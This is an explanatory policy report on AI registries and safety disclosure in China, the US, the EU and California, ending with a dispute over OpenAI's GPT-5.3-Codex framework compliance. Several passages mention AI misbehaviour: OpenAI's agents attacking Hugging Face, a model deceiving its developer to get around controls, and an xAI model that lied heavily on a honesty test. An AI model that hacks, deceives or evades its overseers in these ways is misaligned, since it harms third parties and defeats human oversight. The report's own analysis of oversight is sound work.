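Many products are also missing from the lists. According to the law firm Merits & Tree's *Artificial Intelligence Monthly* (2026), the CAC reported in July 2026 that a campaign against abuses in AI applications had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. The lists of generative services and apps together had about 1,600 entries at the end of June. The comparison is loose, because a product can break rules unrelated to filing and some of the 14,000 may have been on a list. Even so, the figures make it unlikely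 that the lists cover nearly everything on the market.

### Mapping an industry from the lists

Researchers have mostly used the lists to map China's AI industry. The most ambitious attempt, Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, combined the deep synthesis and generative AI lists into a spreadsheet of 3,739 entries, current to April 2025. The consultancy recorded each tool's number, approval date, name, owner and province, any description, and whether it served businesses or consumers. It added its own labels for sector and state ties.

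The entries had 2,353 distinct company names, which Trivium China reduced to roughly 2,000 companies because many names belonged to subsidiaries of the same group. About 22% of the tools came from owners with ties to the state, including companies in which a state fund held only part of the equity. Foreign companies accounted for 0.5%. Nearly 80% of the entries came from Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu.

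The number of entries a company has is a poor guide to how advanced its AI is, because a company with many apps and subsidiaries will have many entries even if it does no advanced research. Alibaba and its affiliate Ant had 66 entries and the games company NetEase had 37, while DeepSeek had three. Alibaba's included a customer-service chatbot, a generator of dance videos and a tool that writes minutes of video calls.

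Trivium China tried to identify the serious developers by looking at the 1,104 tools offered to other businesses. A company that sells access to its model is more likely to have built one, but this is an inference from its business model. The term "large model" appeared in 971 entries, some of which were also in that group. The analyst who compiled the data suspected that most of these were lightly adjusted copies of models such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. The public fields can't confirm this because they don't show which model an entry was derived from or how much computing was used to train it.

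The added labels also have weaknesses. Trivium China used DeepSeek's model to assign each entry to a sector and checked a sample of 500. It identified state ties through batch searches of government databases and warned that some would be wrong. Later users of the spreadsheet can easily miss these caveats. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* repeated the main counts, called the registry comprehensive, and said that every public-facing generative AI service must register. The law requires registration only for services that meet the public-opinion test.

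The lists are better evidence of where and when companies file. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* used registry data to track who was building what across the country, and concluded that local governments were shaping clusters of AI companies by using public money to compete with one another. This work didn't require a survey of companies, and other researchers can check it against the same entries.

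### Advertising, and little sign of rivals

Officials and companies also use the lists for publicity. In *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), the Beijing city government said the city had more than 200 registered large models, 30% of the national total. Tim Cook, Apple's executive chairman, said in Shanghai in October 2026 that Apple Intelligence had approval for China, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). The phone maker Xiaomi responded to the July notice by describing its range of in-house models, while its competitor OPPO called its own filing a routine compliance step.

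There is little evidence that rivals use the lists against each other. A company could watch them for a competitor's new products, and the Apple entry revealed a regulatory step before the launch. But there appears to be no study of this comparable to the work on EDGAR download records, and no documented case of a company changing its plans after reading a competitor's entry. The descriptions are too vague to help anyone copy a model.

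App stores have a stronger reason to care about a developer's legal status. On 31 July 2023, about two weeks before the generative AI measures took effect, a leading store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. Xie and Zhao quote the store's explanation, which cited the deep synthesis rules and missing licences, including one from the industry ministry. The store may never have consulted the CAC's lists, but a distributor that wants to avoid trouble with the regulator can cut off an app faster than most courts could.

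### What an entry proves about safety

An entry is good evidence that a named company submitted a service and that officials accepted it. For generative AI, it also implies that the company did some form of security assessment. The aims of the rules determined what the company had to assess.

The deep synthesis provisions open with the goals of promoting "core socialist values" and protecting national security and citizens' rights. Articles 4 and 6 require providers to keep to the correct political direction and forbid using their services to spread fake news or damage the country's image. Developers of generative AI tools must show how their products avoid 31 categories of risk. The WIRED article's examples are age and gender discrimination, psychological harm and violations of core socialist values. Some of these are real harms to users, but they are very different from the deaths and billion-dollar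 losses that define catastrophic risk in New York and California.

A service that passes must presumably refuse some requests, so its developer has at least some control over what it produces. This is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because a model can reliably avoid a banned political topic and still give useful help to someone planning to attack a power grid. The public entry contains no test results for that kind of ability, or for whether the model would resist a determined effort to get around its restrictions. The confidential self-assessments might contain such results, but outsiders cannot check.

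The filing procedure could matter more than the published entries. Sheehan and Du argued in 2022 that even a skeletal registry would show Chinese officials what they did not know and give them a structure for demanding more information. Less than a year later, the generative AI measures added a security assessment. A government that can delay a launch could, in principle, require tests of whether a model could help with weapons or lead to loss of control, and refuse to approve a model that failed. New York's registration involves no such approval. A reader cannot tell from the Chinese lists whether officials have ever used their power in this way.

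The filing test also suits catastrophic risk poorly, because it depends on a service's influence over the public, not on the model's size or ability. A simple chatbot may need an entry, but a laboratory that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and uses it only in-house has no public service to file, even if its agents can do what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026.

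## 2023 to 2026: reporting large models to Washington and Brussels

The US and the EU based their reporting tests mainly on a model's size, rather than on a service's influence over the public, as China does. A developer may therefore have to report a model before anyone outside the company has used it. The US government asked for these reports in confidence and dropped the requirement in less than fifteen months. Reports to the EU are also confidential, but EU law requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to publish a list of the models concerned.

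### Proposals for a registry of models

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) called on governments to register large models. Gillian Hadfield held a chair in technology and society at the University of Toronto and advised OpenAI on policy, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Tim O'Reilly ran a technology publishing company. They argued that each developer knew what it was building and which safety tests it was running but could only guess about the others, and that governments knew only what the companies had chosen to reveal.

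Three writers proposed a government registry of large AI models, like those that already exist for companies, securities brokers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Developers would describe each model to a secure office, perhaps in the Commerce or Energy Department, without handing over the model or its training data. Officials could use the descriptions to enforce existing laws, such as export controls and restrictions on biological weapons, and would learn enough about AI to advise on new ones. The proposal contained no safety requirements, but lawmakers could later add a licensing system to the registry.

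McKernon, Glasser, Hadfield and colleagues (2024) worked out the idea in detail in *AI Model Registries*. They pointed out how much information regulators in other fields collect. For example, anyone who makes or imports more than a tonne of a chemical in the EU each year has to register it and supply safety data.

| | 2023 proposal | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those near or slightly above GPT-4 | Those above the generation already on the market |
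| What developers file | Size, training methods, training data and known capabilities | Size, training compute and data, outline of the design, hardware, security, test results, uses, and monitoring after release |
| Who may read it | Government, in confidence | Approved officials; the public can check only whether a model is registered |
| Penalties for developers | Substantial, including removal from the registry | Fines, such as a percentage of turnover |

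The 2024 version would have required developers to register a model before releasing it and to review the entry twice a year. To limit the paperwork, they could group related models into families and keep full details only for the most capable ones.

Test results are the part of this filing most directly related to safety. McKernon and colleagues thought the science of testing was too immature for a government to require particular tests, so developers would report only on the tests they had chosen to run. A company could therefore file a complete entry without ever having checked whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

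Both proposals would have made it illegal to use an unregistered model as well as to release one. A hospital chain buying a scheduling assistant built on a large model, for example, would look the model up on a public page or ask the developer for a certificate. If it found no listing and got no certificate, it would have to buy something else, and the developer would lose the sale without any official having to discover the violation. McKernon and colleagues expected this to work best between businesses, since prosecuting every person who used an unregistered chatbot would waste public money.

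The hospital's search would confirm that a named developer had registered a named model, which is more specific than a list of firms. The hospital would learn nothing about the model's safety, because a model would not have to meet any standard to be registered. McKernon and colleagues warned of "safety-washing", in which insensitive tests lead the public to believe that a model is safe. They also suggested a logo or "stamp of approval" for developers to show in their products, which seems likely to create the same false impression.

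Hadfield and colleagues also argued that registration would separate scrupulous developers from those with something to hide, because the latter would try to avoid it. That is true only if someone can find the developers that avoid registering. Checks by customers would expose some developers that sell unregistered models, but would miss a company that uses its model only in-house.

McKernon and colleagues had serious reasons for keeping the rest of the registry secret. Test results could show criminals how to misuse a model, data centre locations could invite sabotage, and training details could help competitors and encourage a race between developers. The proposal also listed less public scrutiny and less resistance from the laboratories as practical advantages of a private registry. Less scrutiny is a drawback for everyone else, because outsiders could not check how carefully officials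 read the filings, which they could do with New York City's public bias audits.

A later argument questioned whether governments should focus on models at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, described a debate between regulating models and regulating their uses, and argued that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead. (Dean Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy after co-writing the paper.)

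There is a good case for registering companies rather than models when the subject is safety practice, because much of it is set company-wide. A developer usually has the same rules for all its models on how to guard model weights, what staff may do with unreleased models and who can halt a launch. A registry of models would have to repeat these arrangements for each model, and one that starts at release would miss models still in the laboratory. New York's act combines the two approaches by using a model's training compute to help decide which companies must register.

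### The Commerce Department's questions

President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told the US Commerce Department to require information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security. Such tasks include helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks and escaping human control through deception.

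The order set the reporting threshold for most models at 10^26 operations, the figure that California and New York later used. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

On 26 January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September, it published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would require regular reports.

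A company that decided in March to begin a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in September would have had to send the bureau a short email by 15 April, covering everything it planned above the threshold until 15 October. The company would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions, 14 days to complete any answer the bureau found incomplete, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. It would notify the bureau every quarter after that. Once it had nothing more to report, it would still have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row.

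The questions had to cover four subjects:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm, and what the company did in response
- anything else about safety, reliability or national security

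The bureau wanted to see tests of whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, influence real events or copy itself. These questions are much closer to safety practice than anything in New York's registration form.

The reports served a military purpose. Their legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information on whether American industry can supply the national defence. The bureau wanted to know whether models were reliable enough to put into military equipment, whether an enemy could sabotage them, and what an enemy could do with models of its own.

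The draft rule also covered owners of very large computing clusters, which gave the bureau a possible way to check what developers told it. It required owners to report a cluster if its theoretical maximum was above 10^20 operations per second and its machines were linked by sufficiently fast connections. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days, though real training runs are slower. If a company reported such a cluster but no large training run, officials would have reason to ask why.

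Training consists largely of multiplying two numbers and adding a third, and the rule counted each such step as two operations. A run with 6 × 10^25 of these steps therefore totaled 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which was over the threshold. A developer that counted each step as one operation would have put the same run below it. An outsider comparing two developers' compute figures would need to know that both had counted the same way.

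Outsiders would not have seen the answers, because the Defense Production Act forbids publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. The draft rule did not provide for a list of filers either, so outsiders could not have confirmed a company's claim that it was reporting to the government, or known whether a company that said nothing was reporting.

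The public could learn what the bureau planned to ask and roughly how many companies it expected to answer. The bureau estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and described them all as well-resourced technology companies. It expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split equally among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's time. That is enough time for fairly detailed answers but hardly enough for a new programme of safety testing, so the bureau was evidently asking for results that companies already had.

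President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, before the department had adopted the rule. Trump could do this alone because the reporting duty came from an executive order, whereas repealing New York's registration requirement would take a vote of the legislature.

### Notifying Brussels

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. That is a tenth of the American figure, so the developer of a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations must notify the Commission, but the model falls outside the New York act. The Commission is reviewing the EU threshold.

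Systemic risk under the EU's AI Act is also broader than New York's catastrophic risk. It includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) gives damage to democratic processes as another example.

A developer must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks. The two weeks start when the model meets the threshold or when it becomes known that it will, according to Recital 112 in the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the act. The second date can be much earlier. If a laboratory commits on 1 March to a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations, it should notify the office by 15 March, even if the run will not pass 10^25 until the summer.

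The developer can use that notification to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. It might show, for instance, that an inefficient training run produced a model far behind the leading ones. If the Commission finds the argument poorly supported, it rejects the argument and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate models itself. Recital 113, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces under that title, covers models whose developers failed to notify the Commission. It also provides for alerts from a scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts and held its first meeting shortly before August 2026. The Commission can designate a model even if its training run is below the threshold, because it may also consider test results, the number of users and the tools the model can operate.

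A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed. It must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

This process is not public. Developers send notifications and requests for reassessment through EU SEND, a confidential document service, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Reports of serious incidents also go through EU SEND, as do the safety frameworks and model reports of companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice. The AI Office, unlike New York's office, therefore receives those frameworks directly.

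The AI Office can investigate what it receives. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists powers to demand documents, commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. The office has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

### The list that Article 52 requires

Article 52(6) of the AI Act is the only part of this procedure meant to produce a public record. The Commission must ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. The article sets no deadline for publishing the first version.

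There was no sign of that list by late 2026, so outsiders cannot use it to identify any models. It does not appear on the Commission's page on the duties of general-purpose developers, in its guidelines or on its page on the Code of Practice. The Commission's announcement of 31 July 2026 does not mention it either, though it would have been a natural place to do so, since it covered the start of enforcement, new channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and a first list of more than 180 organizations that had signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.

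The Commission may have delayed publication because it is still deciding contested cases, or because it wants to settle the threshold before publishing names that a new threshold would remove. Some developers may also have claimed that the existence of an unreleased model is a trade secret. None of these explanations is officially confirmed.

Without the list, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer notified the Commission about a model, whether it contested the classification, or what the Commission decided. Independent estimates of training compute can suggest which models exceed the threshold, but a developer may know of a reason why its model does not.

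This became a practical problem in September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. But the Commission would not say which versions were available in the EU, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports, citing the German technology site heise. An up-to-date list might have answered part of that question.

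Even a complete list would not show how well officials knew the models on it, because they could have a model's name without having access to the model. The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model only after a delay of months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

The act also creates a separate EU database of high-risk AI systems, covering uses in areas such as hiring and policing. Providers will have to register those systems under rules that have been postponed to 2 December 2027.

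### Who signed the Code of Practice

The public list shows which companies have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter covers systemic risk, and it is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose that risk.

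Signing the code makes it easier for a company to demonstrate compliance with the act. The European Commission said it would focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhered to the code. A company that does not sign must still obey the act and show by other means that it does.

About 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, according to Euronews (2025). Meta refused, saying that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

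Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) had reported the plan the day before the list came out. xAI considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). The Commission put xAI in a note below the main list and said the company would have to show compliance on those two subjects another way.

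That note is more informative than the main list because it names one commitment that a company made and two that it declined. The other entries give only company names, so they don't show which models a company has, whether any of them poses systemic risk or whether the company has kept its promises. A small firm whose models were trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations can sign all three chapters without having to do anything under the safety chapter.

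The list of signatories also changed between April and September 2026. In April the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories besides xAI, and by September it listed 21. Eight small organizations, including Accexible, Lawise and Humane Technology, were no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The eight may have withdrawn, closed or turned out not to provide general-purpose models. The page gives no reason and keeps no record of former signatories, so a reader who saw only the September version would not know that they had signed.

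The code is voluntary, so absence from the list is not a violation. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on it, and neither is Meta. Outsiders cannot tell from the list alone whether each one complies with the law by other means, ignores it or has no duties under it. The Commission expects developers that have not signed to report how they intend to comply, but those reports also go through EU SEND, so the public can see that Meta rejected the code but not what it proposed to do instead.

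Journalists mostly used the list to sort companies into those that had signed and those that had not, which left out some detail. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) opens by listing xAI with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as having "signed on", and Meta as the company that declined. Euronews did explain that xAI had signed only one chapter. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, relayed the news in *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025). The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

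According to the Commission, a company that signs the code signals its intent to follow it. The list of signatories is therefore weak evidence of compliance, and commentators can read too much into it. Lawfare, for example, named five signatories and described the code as "guiding voluntary compliance" since August 2025. That may well be true, but confirming that a company followed the code would require its safety framework, its model reports and some way to check them against what happened inside the company.

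The list of signatories probably matters most to the companies on it. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines. If so, outsiders can infer from a signature what a company has promised and something about how closely officials will look at it. Lighter scrutiny makes sense if signatories are more careful than other developers, but nobody can establish that from a list of names.

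OpenAI had been on the list of signatories for almost a year when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Signing the code therefore doesn't guarantee that such incidents won't happen, but one incident can't show whether the code makes them less likely. By October, incidents at AI labs had led to the first enforcement test of the EU's rules, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

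## 2025 to 2026: California's published safety documents and the first outside checks

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to post their safety frameworks on their own websites, but the state keeps no public list of the companies that must do so. Researchers, campaigners and reporters have had almost a year to check these documents, but had to find them without an official list. The EU, by contrast, names the companies that signed its code but receives their safety frameworks in confidence.

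### What developers publish and what only the state sees

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to AGORA's copy of California's statute. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from its own use of its models. New York imposes a nearly identical duty.

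The statute requires a large developer to "comply with" its own framework, which gives outsiders something to check. A developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. But the developer can rewrite the framework without asking the state. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version and a justification. It does not have to list what changed.

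When a large developer releases a model, its transparency report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The developer can include this information in a system card, the longer document in which many developers describe a model's tests and safeguards.

Developers send two kinds of report to California's Office of Emergency Services but not to the public. Large developers send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is only required to review the developers'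 reports.

California's public-records law exempts the incident reports and the internal-use summaries. Starting in 2027, the office must produce a yearly report that combines and anonymizes information about the incidents it has reviewed. If that report covers three incidents, readers won't know whether they happened at three companies or one.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, mostly as death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called that a mistake. OpenAI had asked for the law to "be amended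 to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

Developers can redact their published documents on the same grounds as in New York, such as trade secrets and cybersecurity. Outsiders cannot see the redacted text, so they cannot check whether the redactions are justified.

SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Suppose a company writes that it tested a model for its ability to help make biological weapons. If it never ran a test, the statement is false, and an employee or investigator could prove it. If it ran a poor test that it reasonably thought was adequate,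 the statement is probably lawful. Someone reading only the statement on the company's website could not tell which had happened.

### Working out who has to publish

To list the companies that SB 53 covers, an outsider would have to estimate each developer's training compute, add up its affiliates' revenue, and search its website for a document that could have almost any title. As with New York City's bias audits, failing to find the document would not prove a violation, because the company may fall below one of the thresholds.

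There appears to be no published list of covered companies. The closest substitutes are counts of developers that have published some kind of safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) also found twelve, all of which published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul where leading developers promised to do so.

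Neither count uses SB 53's compute and revenue tests. Some of the twelve may fall outside the law, and a covered company that has published nothing would not appear.

It can be hard to tell which of a developer's safety documents is legally binding. Anthropic has published a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, it announced a separate framework for complying with the law. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this second document is much thinner, because it defines levels of risk without tying binding safeguards to them. If so, Anthropic could break a detailed promise in its older policy without violating its duty to follow its SB 53 framework, although the ban on misleading statements would still apply to the older policy. OpenAI also published a separate framework in May 2026, according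 to an unconfirmed report on TensorFeed (2026), an unsigned website.

The frameworks also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, five of them since February 2026. Anyone who accuses a company of breaking its framework has to know which version was in force at the time of the alleged breach.

### Tracking changes between versions

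Zhu examined how well companies explain such changes. Zhu traced 710 commitments from one version to the next across twelve revisions of safety frameworks. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it or how firmly it bound the company. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

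xAI had published no account of its four revisions. The other eight revisions, by six developers, contained 392 material changes.

| The developer's account of the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified it and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Mentioned the commitment or its general type, but not how it changed | 134 | 34% |
| Did not mention it | 118 | 30% |

Under a strict standard, Zhu counts a change as "silent" if it falls into either of the last two rows, which gives 252 out of 392, or 64%. Under a lenient standard, only the last row counts.

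Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Under the strict standard, companies made 70% of these changes silently, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. In one case, Google DeepMind's threshold for models that could speed up AI research had used a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as its example. The new version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

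A company can weaken a promise without weakening its practice, since it may drop a commitment it found useless and put the effort elsewhere. Zhu also draws no conclusion about motive. The people who write these announcements may just prefer to describe what they have added.

The lenient figure is more reliable. Language models did the first round of coding and the later checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. When two other models coded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether the company had fully or only partly announced a change, but agreed much more closely on whether it had mentioned the change at all.

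SB 53's requirement that companies justify changes seems to have made little difference so far. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after it, though eight revisions are too few to establish a trend. This isn't surprising, because a company can explain why it revised a document without listing every change.

A marked-up copy showing every edit solves most of this problem. Anthropic has published such copies for several revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not for the largest revision, version 3.0. The company explained why it had loosened commitments that had applied regardless of what competitors did, but it did not mention in that explanation that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

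Outsiders have even less information about the framework Anthropic wrote for SB 53. Its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from its website. Anyone checking in December whether the company had followed its March version would need a copy saved while that version was online.

### Comparing promises with releases

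The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, keeps a public tracker of changes to their safety policies and apparent violations. Gallagher, who writes for the project, describes two cases in which the group compared a framework with a model release.

In August 2025, xAI wrote that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on it. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Both figures were in public documents, so anyone could compare them, but SB 53 was not yet in force.

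The second case rests more on inference. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed to new risk evaluations for updates with a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, that the existing evaluations applied, and that Google had done further safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. The Midas Project concluded that Deep Think had probably been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The timing makes that plausible, but only Google knows which model Deep Think used.

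### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that the company had violated SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, called the case a potential first test of the law.

The allegation depends on two documents that OpenAI published. Under the first, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking. It can do so by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. Before "large-scale internal deployment" of such a model, meaning large-scale use inside OpenAI, the framework requires safeguards that include protection "against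 misalignment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

The second document is OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The model passed the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The card also describes how OpenAI monitored the model's internal use. The monitoring was not in real time, so it could not prevent harm, and OpenAI wrote that it would not be adequate for the formal report on internal safeguards that its framework describes.

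The Midas Project's conclusion follows fairly directly. OpenAI treated the model as High, the framework requires misalignment safeguards for High models in large-scale internal use, and OpenAI's own description suggests it lacked them. Press coverage focused on the public release, but this rule covers internal use. OpenAI did have safeguards against misuse by customers, including automated monitoring and restrictions on suspicious accounts.

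OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only when a High level in cybersecurity occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, for example enough to complete a serious cyberattack. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in indirect tests, that OpenAI's own experts had confirmed this, and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

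In the framework, the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column that describes the risk. The next column, which lists the required safeguards, doesn't mention autonomy. It does limit some safeguards to external deployment and others to large-scale internal deployment, so OpenAI added conditions where it wanted them.

A separate table gives OpenAI some support. Its entry for long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report if a model is High in any tracked category. OpenAI could argue that this entry applies only to models with long-range autonomy, and that the cybersecurity rule should work the same way. The framework is somewhat untidy, but its line on cybersecurity safeguards is clear enough to favour the Midas Project's reading. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed, according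 to Gallagher.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company would have to know that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no robust test for such autonomy and had to rely on proxies. It treated the model's hacking ability as High because it could not rule that level out, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy.

The system card also reports that experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. The experts may have been directing the model, so this doesn't show that it had long-range autonomy. Outsiders could show only that OpenAI had not ruled it out.

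If the case reached a court, OpenAI's good faith might protect it from liability for its statements about compliance. SB 53 has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so the court would probably have to decide what the framework required. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by revising the framework before it started using the model. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires little more than choosing a safety plan, being honest about it and changing it as needed.

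The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No finding on the allegation was public by early December 2026.

The Midas Project made a second allegation in September 2026, reported in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its new Astra models. This kind of claim is easier to check because anyone can look for a missing document, while the earlier dispute depended on what happened inside OpenAI.

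California has since acted against OpenAI over different events. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed the company in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also calls the company a public nuisance.

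The lawsuit concerns cybersecurity incidents, so it does not settle the questions about GPT-5.3-Codex. But a subpoena can compel disclosure of internal records that the Midas Project had no way to obtain.

### Two indexes of AI companies

Two groups score developers more broadly. One is at Stanford, and the newest edition of its index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), measures how much companies disclose about their models. Seven of the thirteen companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their main models. The researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

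Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports an average index score of 40 out of 100, a significant drop from the previous year. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14, among the lowest scores in the index's history. According to the same article, neither company shared any information about its training data, the risks of its models or how it reduces those risks.

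A company with a low score may not be careless, since it may run good tests and not publish the results. A company could also gain points by describing mediocre tests in detail. The researchers finished scoring before October 2025, so the results predate SB 53 and cannot show whether it made companies more open.

The second index, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), is also meant to judge conduct. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published it in July. A panel of experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas.

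| Area | Indicators | Highest grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |

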